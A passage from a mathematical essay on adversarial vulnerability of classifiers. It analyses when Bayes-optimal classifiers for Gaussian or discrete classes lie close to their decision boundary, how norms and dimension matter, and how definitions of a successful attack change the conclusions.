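The last column assumes an attacker who moves every coordinate away from zero by the same amount, ε. This raises the average squared coordinate from σ1² to σ1² + 2εσ1√(2/π) + ε², because the average absolute value of a Gaussian coordinate is σ1√(2/π). Setting the new average equal to b² gives ε = 0.022 for any large k.

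Going from one thin direction to 10,000 makes the change needed to fool the optimal classifier about a hundred times larger in the Euclidean norm, but hardly affects it in the largest-coordinate norm. The required change in that norm, 0.022, is less than 6 of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image, so the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 would be more than enough.

Richardson and Weiss are right that their vulnerability theorem holds in any dimension. For any fixed number k of thin directions, the gap goes to zero as σ1 does. But the class has to be thinner when k is larger. With σ2 = 1, a Euclidean gap below 0.1 requires σ1 below about 0.08 for one thin direction and below about 0.0003 for 10,000.

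The reason is that the proof of Lemma 1 moves a point along a single thin direction and treats the evidence from all other coordinates as fixed. If thousands of those coordinates are also thin, each one adds evidence that the point belongs to class 1. At k = 10,000 and σ1 = 0.01, this evidence amounts to about 82,000 on the right-hand side of the boundary equation, compared with 25 in the earlier two-dimensional example. An attacker would have to move the point 2.87 along a single thin direction, but only 2.04 if the change were spread over all of them.

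Richardson and Weiss's data show this effect. The asymmetric version of their digit images, sampled from an MFA model, has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in 778 directions and a broad component with a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula predicts a Euclidean gap of 0.50, and the broad component's different centre adds little to this. The attacks they show on the digits 0 and 6 have a length of 0.5. With only one thin direction, the same standard deviations would give a gap of 0.018.

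Whether a case is safe also depends on the norm. In the example for Theorem 1, σ = 1 and the means are 10 apart in 10,000 dimensions. If the difference between the means is spread evenly over all the coordinates, they differ by only 0.1 in each one. Changing every coordinate by 0.05 is then enough to move a typical point the Euclidean distance of 5 to the boundary. Equal covariance therefore does not protect the optimal classifier against an attacker who is limited only in how much each coordinate can change.

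### Dimension and imperfect classifiers

These calculations are for optimal classifiers. Dimension can also affect a classifier through its mistakes, as Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Their data lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Round Gaussians in many dimensions are similar, because nearly all their points lie in a thin shell.

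A neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. But searching along the inner sphere revealed errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its points. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that this closeness is unavoidable for any classifier that makes errors. If it misclassifies a fixed share of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the dimension. With 1% of the sphere misclassified, the bound is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions. The bound does not apply to a classifier without errors, and a simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned to classify perfectly when it had enough data. High dimension therefore puts even rare errors close to most points on the sphere, but it does not force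 the optimal classifier to make any. *From Approximation to Emergence* also says that this kind of geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Haldar and colleagues tested the effect of adding dimensions without adding information. They put a grey border around every MNIST digit and trained a network on the enlarged images. One such border raised the number of pixels from 784 to 1,156. Wider borders allowed smaller attacks to fool the network, though the required size eventually levelled off when measured in the Euclidean norm.

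The optimal classifier need not behave this way, because the border is the same in every picture and so holds no evidence about the class. For two Gaussians that share a covariance matrix without full rank, *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) gives an optimal rule that puts zero weight on directions in which the data do not vary. If both classes had the same small noise in the border, its contribution to the optimal rule would cancel. The added vulnerability in this experiment therefore comes from learning.

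Haldar and colleagues also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three image resolutions. As the number of coordinates rose from 12,288 to 307,200, the estimated dimension of the data stayed nearly constant, but the networks became easier to fool with a fixed change per coordinate. Part of this may be due to the norm, since the same change per coordinate is five times as large in Euclidean distance at the highest resolution as at the lowest.

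### Data that are not Gaussian

Richardson and Weiss prove a lemma about discrete data (Lemma A.2) that assumes no particular shape for the distributions, so it does not rely on how extremely fast Gaussian densities fall off. Each input is a list of features that take a limited number of values. For example, a feature might be a wavelet coefficient, which measures the strength of a particular pattern in an image, rounded to one of 256 levels. Each class-conditional distribution is then a very large table of probabilities.

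The lemma requires one feature to be nearly constant in class 1, meaning that it takes one value with probability approaching 1. It also requires every combination of feature values to be possible in class 2, a condition that plays the same role as full rank did for Gaussians. If both conditions hold, almost every point of class 1 is one quantisation step (the smallest change that the rounding allows) from the optimal boundary.

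To see why, we can take a point from class 1 that the optimal classifier gets right and move the nearly constant feature by one level. The new point's probability under class 1 is at most the probability that the feature takes its new value in that class, which goes to zero. Its probability under class 2 stays at a fixed positive value, so class 2 eventually becomes the more likely source and the classifier's decision flips.

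Suppose that the feature takes its usual value in all but one in a million members of class 1, and that the exceptions always have the neighbouring value. In class 2, all 256 levels are equally common. Moving the feature from its usual value to the neighbouring one then favours class 2 by about 3,900 to 1. This flips the decision if the other features are neutral, but not if they favour class 1 by more than that.

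Many features can therefore protect class 1 in the discrete case, as many thin directions did in the Gaussian one. Richardson and Weiss note that the exceptional value can have nonzero probability in class 1, as long as that probability is much smaller than the smallest entry in class 2's table. In their two-dimensional illustration, the table has 10,000 entries, so the smallest is at most 1 in 10,000. For an image with 784 features of 256 levels each, the smallest entry is at most about 1 in 10¹⁸⁸⁸. For such images, the lemma's guarantee for almost all of class 1 requires a feature that is effectively constant, although a particular point may flip under much milder conditions.

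The condition on class 2 can fail as well. In pictures of white digits on a black background, a corner pixel is almost always black, whatever the digit. If it is black in every picture of both classes, changing it produces an image that neither class generates, and the two tables give no reason to prefer class 2.

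## Is a difference in covariance necessary or sufficient for vulnerability?

Lemma 1 proves that a difference in covariance can make even the optimal classifier easy to fool. But the optimal classifier can also be just as easy to fool when the covariances are the same, and it can be safe when they differ.

### A fragile classifier with equal covariances

Suppose that two equally common Gaussian classes have means μ and −μ and share one covariance matrix Σ. The optimal boundary is then flat and passes through the origin, and the optimal classifier picks class 1 when

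μᵀΣ⁻¹x > 0

The entries of Σ⁻¹μ are therefore the classifier's weights on the coordinates. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, each weight is the coordinate's mean divided by its variance, so halving a coordinate's standard deviation quadruples its weight.

In one example, a classifier uses two uncorrelated features. The wide feature has means of 1 and −1 in the two classes and a standard deviation of 1 in each. The narrow feature has means of 0.05 and −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The classifier gives the wide feature a weight of 1 and the narrow feature a weight of 500. The narrow feature separates the classes better because its class means lie five standard deviations from their midpoint, compared with one for the wide feature. The classifier misclassifies about 1.7 in ten million unperturbed inputs.

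The distance from each class mean to the boundary is μᵀΣ⁻¹μ divided by the length of Σ⁻¹μ. Here that is 26/500, or 0.052, although the two means are 2 apart. Individual points' distances vary around this value with a standard deviation of 0.01, so an attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 succeeds on all but about one point in 800,000. Both classes are equally vulnerable, whereas with unequal variances the attacker could fool the classifier on nearly all of the compact class but only a small part of the other.

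A classifier that used only the wide feature would have a clean error of 16%, and an attack of size 0.1 would raise its error only to 18%. No classifier does better against an attacker who may change each coordinate by up to 0.1. This follows from a formula for the robust-optimal classifier in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021). For uncorrelated features and equally common classes, the formula moves each feature's mean towards zero by ε, stopping at zero, then divides by the variance as before. With ε = 0.1, the narrow feature's mean of 0.05 becomes zero, so the classifier ignores that feature.

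Changing the narrow feature's means while keeping everything else fixed shows when this feature does harm. These values are for the Bayes-optimal classifier, calculated from the formulas above:

| narrow feature's means | distance from class mean to boundary | clean error | robust error, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| ±0.001 | 0.10 | 15.7% | 49.8% |
| ±0.01 | 0.020 | 7.9% | almost 100% |
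| ±0.05 | 0.052 | 0.00002% | almost 100% |
| ±0.2 | 0.20 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

In the second row, the narrow feature lowers the clean error by about a tenth of a percentage point but raises the robust error from 18% to 50%. The optimal classifier still uses it because it is optimized only for accuracy. The boundary comes closest in the third row, where the two features are equally informative. In the last row, the feature is as narrow as before, but its means are too far apart for the attacker to cover the distance between them, so the classifier is safe.

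*Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) gives more general conditions under which the Bayes-optimal rule for two Gaussians with a shared covariance has a very small clean error but a robust error of at least 50%. It also gives guarantees for a more robust rule that first projects the data onto a subspace, much as the classifier above keeps only the wide feature.

### Two ways of measuring distance

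*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* defines terms for such cases. It labels the classes +1 and −1 and rescales each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over all the data. A feature is useful if its average product with the label is positive, and robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. An attack of size 0.1 lowers the average from 0.71 to 0.64 for the wide feature and from 0.98 to −0.98 for the narrow one, so a classifier that relies on the narrow feature goes from nearly always right to nearly always wrong.

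The "misalignment" in the paper's theoretical section arises in the same shared-covariance model. The Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), measures a perturbation δ in standard deviations of the data, while the attacker measures it by Euclidean length. A step of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation along the wide feature and ten standard deviations along the narrow one. From the mean of a class, the first step lowers the log-density by 0.005 and the second by 50. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) derives the general rule that, of all steps of a given length from a Gaussian's mean, the one along the direction of smallest variance reduces the likelihood most.

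Theorem 1 of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs* puts a number on the mismatch. The learner fits a Gaussian to each class, and its loss at a point is the negative log-density of that point under its own class. The attacker tries to raise this loss but pays a price for the size of the perturbation, set by a constant C. Up to a constant factor, the attack raises the average loss by

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

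where d is the number of coordinates and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each eigenvalue s of Σ contributes (1 + 1/(Cs − 1))² − 1, which becomes very large as s approaches 1/C from above. In the two-feature example with C = 20,000, the narrow feature contributes 3 and the wide one 0.0001. If the two features shared the same total variance equally, they would contribute only 0.0004 together. The theorem states that, for a fixed total variance, a round cloud always gives the smallest increase.

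This result is about likelihood, not the classifier's decisions, and the formula does not include the class means. If the narrow feature had the same mean in both classes, the optimal classifier would give it no weight and no attack along it could flip a decision, but the formula would still give 3. A narrow feature is therefore not enough for vulnerability in this model; its mean must also differ between the classes.

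The paper then works out what robust training does, meaning training in which an attacker perturbs the examples while the learner fits them. The learned means stay correct, but the learned covariance matrix grows. Along an axis where the data have standard deviation σ, the formula in the paper's Theorem 2 is equivalent to a learned standard deviation of

σ/2 + √(σ²/4 + 1/λ)

where λ gets smaller as the budget grows. The added spread matters most where σ is tiny. In the example, perturbations with a root-mean-square length of 0.1 raise the narrow feature's learned standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.11, and the wide feature's from 1 to only 1.01. The narrow feature's weight falls from 500 times that of the wide feature to about 4 times. The boundary moves from 0.052 to 0.28 from the class means, the clean error rises to 11%, and the robust error at a budget of 0.1 falls to 22%. That is still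 worse than the 18% from ignoring the narrow feature, because this training minimises a likelihood loss and not the number of errors.

The paper does not rule out other causes. It cites work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit such features. Researchers have not settled on this explanation since. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists it alongside several others, including the idea that networks behave too much like linear classifiers around each input.

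### When the classes differ only along the thinnest directions

In the two-feature example, a defender could rely on the wide feature instead of the narrow one. If the wide feature has a mean of zero in both classes, only the narrow feature distinguishes them, and the optimal boundary is 0.05 from each class mean. An attack of size 0.03 then raises the error from almost zero to 2.3%, and one of size 0.05 raises it to 50%.

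Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, consider two Gaussians with a shared covariance whose means differ only along the eigenvectors with the smallest variance. They prove that if the classes are equally common, no classifier has lower error under Euclidean attacks than the Bayes-optimal one, for any attack budget smaller than the distance from a class mean to the midpoint between the means. The boundary is close to the data here because the classes are close together, so changing the training objective cannot help.

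If one class is more common, the Bayes-optimal and robust-optimal classifiers differ. The Bayes-optimal threshold lies nearer the rarer class, and the robust-optimal threshold lies nearer still. The choice of norm also matters. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that when attacks are bounded in the ℓ∞ norm, features are uncorrelated and the classes are equally common, the two classifiers coincide only if the means of all informative features have the same absolute value, and that value is at least ε. They consider this condition too symmetrical to occur in practice.

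### Unequal covariances without fragility

The two perpendicular lines one unit apart have very different covariances, yet a boundary can separate them while staying far from both. This is possible because both classes are thin in the direction that separates them. The concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, with radii of 1 and 1.3, also allow a distant boundary, but for a different reason. In n dimensions, each coordinate has a variance of 1/n on the inner sphere and 1.69/n on the outer one, so the covariances differ in every direction. A spherical boundary of radius 1.15 still classifies every point correctly and is 0.15 away from each sphere.

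Accuracy alone does not single out that boundary. Neither class has any density between the spheres, so a boundary of radius 1.001 also makes no errors on clean data and is also Bayes-optimal. Gaussians avoid this ambiguity because they have some density everywhere. Let two round Gaussians in n dimensions have a common centre and standard deviations of 1/√n and 1.3/√n. When n is large, their points lie in thin shells at radii of about 1 and 1.3, and the earlier formula for many thin directions puts the optimal boundary at

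√(2 ln 1.3 / (1 − 1/1.69)) ≈ 1.134

A typical point of the compact class is therefore 0.134 from the boundary, and a typical point of the other class is 0.166 from it. In 500 dimensions the clean error is about 2 in 100,000, so the optimal classifier is accurate and reasonably robust.

Each coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.045 in the compact class, so the spread in any direction is small compared with the distance to the decision boundary. But each coordinate gives very little evidence about the class. In one dimension, with the same ratio of standard deviations, the optimal classifier would misclassify 26% of the compact class and 62% of the other. With 500 coordinates the evidence adds up, and the attacker has to outweigh the total. Changing only one coordinate would require a move of about 0.5, nearly four times the distance needed when moving straight outwards.

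Networks trained on the spheres in 2018 mostly failed to learn a safe boundary, even though one existed. In Gilmer and colleagues' network, the average distance to the nearest error was 0.18. This is not comparable with the clearance of 0.15, because their attack kept every point on its own sphere, while the clearance is measured straight outwards. The network also confidently assigned some points with a radius above 2 to the inner sphere. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

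Their simpler network, the one with an ellipsoidal boundary, allowed them to see what had gone wrong. The equation of its boundary is

α1z1² + α2z2² + … + αnzn² = 1

where the z's are the input's coordinates after a rotation. It classifies both spheres perfectly if and only if every α lies between 1/1.69 and 1. With unlimited training data, all 500 did. With a million examples, the paper's text reports that 325 of the 500 were outside the range, and a figure caption gives 394. In both cases the estimated error rate was minuscule, at most about one in 10¹¹.

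Such a misshapen boundary can still be accurate because a random point on a high-dimensional sphere has its squared length spread over all the coordinates. Its classification then depends only on the average of the α's, so values that are too large offset others that are too small. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards an axis whose α is wrong. Even a network that started at a perfect solution developed errors within 1,000 further training steps, because training reduced the average loss on typical points while the worst-case loss rose. The fragility here therefore comes from learning rather than from the difference in covariance.

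### When too small a difference is the problem

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, derived a limit that seems to turn the covariance account upside down. They studied classifiers that compute f(x) = xᵀAx and decide by its sign, where A is a symmetric matrix with both positive and negative eigenvalues. Their measure of robustness, ρ, is the average Euclidean distance from a data point to the boundary. For equally common classes and a classifier that makes no errors, their bound becomes

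ρ ≤ √(2K ‖C1 − C2‖*)

C1 and C2 are the classes' second-moment matrices, which contain the average product of each pair of coordinates and equal the covariance matrices if the means are zero. The nuclear norm ‖ ‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which for a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. K limits how much A's largest positive and negative eigenvalues may differ in size. If the classifier makes errors, the bound has an extra term that grows with the error rate.

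The bound comes from the average size of f. If a classifier makes no errors, f is positive on class 1 and negative on class 2, so its average size is half the difference between its two class averages. That difference depends only on A and C1 − C2. If C1 and C2 are nearly equal, f is close to zero at typical points, and a short step along one of A's eigenvectors can change its sign. Robustness is therefore impossible for this family of classifiers when the classes have similar second moments, but may be possible when they differ.

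Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with images of four pixels in a square. In class 1 one of the two columns is bright, and in class 2 one of the two rows is. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in class 1 and darker by a in class 2. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by total brightness, but a perturbation of length 2a is enough to fool it. The quadratic classifier

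f(x) = (x1 − x4)(x2 − x3)

in which each bracket compares two diagonally opposite pixels, detects the direction of the line instead. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to make two opposite pixels equally bright, which takes a perturbation of length 0.71 whatever the value of a. With a = 0.05, the linear classifier's distance is 0.1. The class means are then only 0.2 apart, while the nuclear norm of C1 − C2 is 2.4. The robust classifier works because the classes vary in different directions.

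More flexible classifiers also did better on real images. When Fawzi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with each image scaled to length 1, the average distance to the decision boundary was 0.08 for a linear classifier, 0.19 for a quadratic one and 0.24 for a cubic one. Test error fell from 7% to 1% and then 0.6%.

None of this contradicts Lemma 1, in which a large difference in covariance makes the compact class fragile. The bound is an upper limit, so a large difference permits robustness without guaranteeing it. The bound also applies to an average over both classes. In the one-dimensional example with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, points in the compact class are on average 0.022 from the optimal boundary, and points in the spread-out class are on average 0.77 from it. The overall average is about 0.4, but an attacker can flip every compact point with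 a move of 0.031.

The two results are also about different classifiers. The optimal boundary in that example encloses the compact class, so the predicted class must change as x moves out from the centre. No classifier of the form f(x) = xᵀAx can do this, because f has no constant term and scaling x leaves its sign unchanged. Such a classifier also does no better than guessing on the shared-covariance classes with means μ and −μ, because their second-moment matrices are identical and f takes the same value at x and −x.

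### What makes a thin direction dangerous

Equal and unequal covariances lead to fragile classifiers through the same mechanism. Let t be position along a direction in which each class varies independently of its other coordinates, with means t1 and t2 and standard deviations σ1 and σ2. As a Gaussian point moves along this direction, the log-odds in favour of class 1 change at the rate

(t − t2)/σ2² − (t − t1)/σ1²

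If the standard deviations are equal, the log-odds change at a rate of (t1 − t2)/σ², which is large when σ is small and the means differ. In the two-feature example the rate is 1,000, so a move of 0.01 changes the log-odds by 10. If the means are equal and σ1 is much smaller than σ2, the rate is approximately −(t − t1)/σ1², which grows quickly in magnitude as the point moves away from the mean. Lemma 1 covers this case. If both the means and the standard deviations are equal, the rate is zero however small σ is.

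The optimal classifier is therefore fragile when directions of tiny variance carry predictive information and the attacker's perturbation is large enough to change it. A difference in covariance is one way for such information to arise. The perturbation was too small when the narrow feature's means were 0.2 from the midpoint, and when the evidence was spread across 500 coordinates.

Real images vary so little in some directions that a boundary there would be close to most of them. Gilmer and colleagues compared two flat boundaries in the space of MNIST digits. The first cut off the most extreme 1% of images along a high-variance direction, and the average distance from an image to the region beyond it was about 6.6. The second cut off 0.01% along a low-variance direction, and the average distance was 0.084. A classifier that changed its answer at the second boundary would make very few errors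 on clean data, but nearly every image would be close to an error.

A trained classifier can also be vulnerable along directions that carry no information about the class and in which the data vary little or not at all. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) analyses a linear problem in which only k of the d weights affect accuracy, so many classifiers are Bayes-optimal. Gradient descent from random weights can reach an optimal classifier with a high robust error, and the problem gets worse as d grows. If the data do not vary in the remaining directions, ignoring them never increases the robust error, as Dobriban and colleagues prove.

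Stray weights also do more harm in some directions than in others. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) compares linear classifiers that match the true rule equally well but have their mistaken weight in different directions. Classifiers are easier to attack when this weight lies in low-variance directions than when it lies in high-variance ones. A wrong weight in a low-variance direction causes few errors on clean inputs because the data hardly vary there, but an attacker can move an input in that direction as easily as in any other.

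## Does crossing the optimal boundary count as a successful attack?

So far, we have counted an attack as successful whenever it pushes an input across the decision boundary. But the other class is more probable beyond the optimal boundary, so the optimal classifier's new answer is the better guess. Whether the attack has succeeded depends on how researchers define the correct answer for an altered input, and they do so in at least three ways.

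### Three definitions of success

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they compare with the classifier's answer at the altered input x′:

- **Prediction change:** the classifier's answer at the original input x.
- **Corrupted instance:** the true label of x.
- **Error region:** the true label of x′.

Richardson and Weiss use the prediction-change definition, which they call the most common and practical choice. They measure average attack size only on inputs that the classifier originally got right, and for those inputs the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions are equivalent. The robust error calculated in earlier sections uses the corrupted-instance definition.

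All three definitions agree if the classifier classifies x correctly and the true label is the same at x and x′. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity". They consider it a reasonable assumption for pictures that look alike to people, but not in general.

The definitions can disagree completely when truth proximity fails. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of strings of zeros and ones whose label depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping one of those bits always changes the true label, so a perfect classifier must change its answer too. Its risk is therefore 100% under the corrupted-instance definition and zero under the error-region definition. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the error-region definition for this reason, but admit that it requires knowing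 the true labels of points outside the training data.

The error-region definition is not always more lenient to the learner. Suppose the true rule is "yes if bits 1 and 2 are both one", but a learner wrongly requires bits 1 to 20 all to be one. By a formula from Diochnos and colleagues, an attacker has to flip 10 bits of a random string, on average, to change this learner's prediction. Setting bits 1 and 2 to one is nearly always enough to make the learner wrong, and that takes one flip on average.

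### The objection that the classifier is right

In the running example, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, the optimal boundary is 0.030 from the common centre. Suppose an attacker moves a class 1 input from 0.01 to 0.05, where, as before, the odds in favour of class 2 are about 2,700 to 1. Anyone who knew both densities and saw only the altered input would agree with the classifier that it belongs to class 2. If the attacker had stopped just past the boundary, at 0.031, the odds would have been only 1.2 to 1.

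Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, build this objection into their definition of an adversarial example for alterations that keep an image on the surface near which the data lie. The altered image counts only if the classifier gets it wrong and its original class is still the most probable one. They criticise Tsipras and colleagues' 2018 argument that accuracy and robustness conflict, because it allows the true label to change. Under their definition, no attack on the optimal classifier can succeed, whatever the covariances, because its answer changes only where another class becomes more probable.

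If the true label at each point is the more probable class there, the three definitions give these error rates for the optimal classifier in the running example:

| definition | compact class, ε = 0.031 | spread-out class, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| prediction change | 100% | 1.6% |
| corrupted instance | 100% | 3.2% |
| error region | 0% | 0% |

The figures for the spread-out class differ between the first two rows because the corrupted-instance definition also counts inputs that were misclassified before any attack. The version of the truth that produces the zeros in the last row also counts the optimal classifier's errors on unattacked inputs as correct. About 2.4% of unattacked class 2 inputs fall inside the boundary, where the optimal classifier labels them class 1.

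Petersen and Zech prove that an optimal classifier has no adversarial examples, in their sense, if the data "exhaust the domain", meaning that every point either could come from one of the classes or is nonsense. If class 2 is Gaussian with a full-rank covariance, its density is positive everywhere, so the condition holds. The objection therefore applies under the full-rank assumption that Lemma 1 needs.

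An optimal classifier can be wrong at an altered input if the alteration moves it to a region that contains no data. In a simplified version of one of Petersen and Zech's examples, all the data lie on a horizontal line from −1 to 1, and the true label depends on whether an input is left or right of the centre. A boundary through the centre that rises by only 0.1 per unit of horizontal distance classifies every unaltered input correctly. But moving the input at 1 up by slightly more than 0.1 flips the decision, even though the input is still right of the centre and its true label is the same.

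### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the input still came from class 1 after being moved, just as a spam message is still spam after its sender rewords it. The odds of 2,700 to 1 are for an *unattacked* input at 0.05, and they change once there are attackers. If an attacker alters more than about 1.6% of class 1 inputs and spreads them evenly between 0.04 and 0.06 on both sides of the centre, an input at 0.05 is more likely to come from class 1 than from class 2.

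A theorem by Pydi and Jog supports this reply. They prove that an attacker who can move each input by at most ε can do exactly as much harm as one who can replace each class's distribution with any other that can be reached by moving probability no further than ε. Robust error is therefore the ordinary error on the worst such replacement. On this view, the Bayes-optimal classifier is fragile because it is optimal for the original distribution, which the attacked inputs no longer follow.

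Another reply is that a person sees no change. Petersen and Zech define an input's true label as the one a person would give it, even for an input that could not occur in the data, such as a photograph with added noise. In Richardson and Weiss's asymmetric face data, a change too small for a person to see is enough to switch the optimal classifier's answer from "male" to "female".

However, this reply conflicts with the one-dimensional example. If people label the inputs by looking at them and cannot tell 0.01 from 0.05, they would give both the same label. Class 2 then could not be 2,700 times more common at 0.05, and 1.6% of class 2 could not lie between the boundary and 0.05. If the labels come from elsewhere, such as a biopsy for a medical scan, the fact that a person sees no change is not evidence that the true label stayed the same.

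The reply is stronger when there are many thin directions, because unattacked inputs then almost never occur near the boundary. With 100 such directions and the same standard deviations, the optimal boundary has a radius of 0.30. The probability that an unattacked class 2 input falls inside it is below 1 in 10¹³⁰, and so is the probability that an unattacked class 1 input falls outside it. Class 2 still has the higher density just outside the boundary, but nobody will ever observe an unattacked input from either class there. The judgment that class 2 is more probable there therefore depends entirely on extending the Gaussian formula far beyond the data.

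Attacks on trained networks do seem to move images off the surface on which the data lie. Stutz and colleagues generated letters from 1,000 fonts by known transformations, such as rotation and scaling, so they knew this surface exactly. They attacked networks trained on these letters and found the point on the surface nearest to each altered image. That point was almost always the original image, so the attacks had left the surface nearly at right angles. If both classes have zero density at an altered image, as with a changed corner pixel in the digit images, their densities don't determine its true label.

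The objection is therefore convincing when unattacked inputs from class 2 occur at the altered point, as they do in one dimension, and the classifier cannot detect the attack. It is much weaker when neither class ever produces such an input.

### Attacks that leave the truth unchanged

One way to avoid the dispute is to count only attacks that leave the true label unchanged. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* calls these attacks "consistent" and works out when they exist for linear classifiers. The true score, a sum of the entries of the input x weighted by w*, determines the label or its probability. The learned classifier computes its own score with weights w and predicts the label from the sign of that score.

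In the paper, an attack must leave the true score exactly unchanged. This is stricter than preserving the label, so the results are a lower bound on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks. Ordinary robust error is an upper bound.

To keep the true score fixed, the attacker has to move at right angles to w*. Only the part of w at right angles to w*, written w⊥, then affects the classifier's score, and a Euclidean step of length ε changes that score by at most ε‖w⊥‖. The smallest consistent attack on x therefore has length

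κ(x) = |w·x| / ‖w⊥‖

A classifier whose weights point in exactly the same direction as w* has no w⊥, so no consistent attack on it exists. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the probability that a consistent attack exists within a budget ε is

2Φ(ε‖w⊥‖ / √(wᵀΣw)) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The denominator is the standard deviation of the classifier's score, so attacks are easier when the score varies little from input to input.

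In high dimensions, even a small misalignment is enough to make many inputs vulnerable to small consistent attacks. Suppose inputs have 3,072 coordinates, the same variance in every direction and a typical length of 1, and the cosine of the angle between w and w* is 0.99. If the true rule is noiseless, the classifier misclassifies only 4.5% of unattacked inputs. But by the formula, a consistent attack of length 0.1 exists for 57% of inputs. The paper also points out that for weights drawn from a continuous distribution, even the best possible learner remains somewhat misaligned after any finite number of examples per dimension.

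To study the effect of covariance, the paper lets the variances along the axes of the data follow a power law, with the i-th variance proportional to 1/i^β. Total variance stays fixed, so a larger β concentrates it in the first few directions. The true weights point along the first axis, and the learned weights have a fixed correlation of 0.5 with them. The remaining weight is spread either over the next 10 axes or over all the later ones, where the variance is low. For 100 dimensions and a budget of 1, a tenth of the inputs' typical length, the formula gives these probabilities that a consistent attack exists:

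| β | stray weight on the next 10 axes | stray weight on the later axes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 61% |
| 1 | 24% | 30% |
| 2 | 16% | 17.5% |

Attacks become rarer here as the variances become more unequal, because the true weights lie along the direction that gains variance and inputs therefore tend to lie further from the boundary. If the true weights instead pointed along the axis with the least variance, and the stray weight lay on the ten axes next to it, the probability at β = 1 would be 95%.

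These results assume a single covariance matrix for all inputs, so they don't directly test the effect of unequal class covariances. But the argument about perfect alignment still applies. If the true score is the log-odds between two classes, the Bayes-optimal classifier's answer depends only on that score, whatever the class covariances. A consistent attack leaves the score unchanged, so it cannot change the optimal classifier's answer, though it can reveal failures of learning in a trained classifier.

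### Which conclusions depend on the definition

The claim that unequal covariance makes the *optimal* classifier vulnerable holds under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Under the error-region definition, it is false whenever the true label at each point is the more probable class. Any vulnerability must then come from learning. The same is true of the optimal classifiers that are fragile even with equal covariances.

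The definition also determines which classifier is safer. Suppose a designer moves the boundary in the running example from 0.030 to 0.1 and the attacker's budget is 0.031. The error on the compact class falls from 100% to almost zero under the corrupted-instance definition, but it rises from zero to 100% under the error-region definition, because the attacker can now move every compact input it starts from to a point that the classifier wrongly assigns to class 1. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which the attacker can reach the whole input space. The best classifier then gives the same answer everywhere under the corrupted-instance definition, while under the error-region definition it is the true rule. The robust-optimal classifier can differ from the Bayes-optimal one only because robust error uses the original input's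 label.

The distance from the data to the optimal boundary is the same under all three definitions of a successful attack, and so are the conditions under which it shrinks to zero. Richardson and Weiss's robustness theorems also hold under all three, because if no small change flips the optimal classifier's decision on a correctly classified input, no small attack on that input succeeds under any of them.

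The definitions also agree when a trained network fails where the optimal classifier does not. Suppose both classify an input correctly, and a small change then flips the network's answer but not the optimal classifier's. The original class is still the more probable one, so the network's new answer differs from its old answer, the original label and the true label at the altered input.

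## How far can the boundary be moved away, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Lemma 1 proves that the most accurate rule, the Bayes-optimal classifier, can be easy to attack, but not that every accurate rule is. A slightly less accurate rule might have a boundary much further from the compact class. As before, an attack succeeds if the classifier no longer gives an input its original label.

The earlier example with separate centres shows that the two claims can differ widely. The compact class has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and the spread-out class has its centre at 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The Bayes-optimal boundary lies only about 0.1 from the compact centre, so an attacker with a budget of 1 can push every compact point across it, and the robust error is 50%. Moving the boundary points out to 1.07 on the side facing class 2 and 1.15 on the far side reduces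 the robust error to about one in a billion. The clean error is still only about one in 10¹⁵, so accuracy and robustness hardly conflict in this case.

Accuracy and robustness can also conflict badly. In the two-feature example with a shared covariance matrix, the robust-optimal rule has a clean error of 16%. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, warns against confusing the robust error of the Bayes-optimal rule with the lowest robust error that any rule can reach.

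### The lowest robust error any classifier can reach

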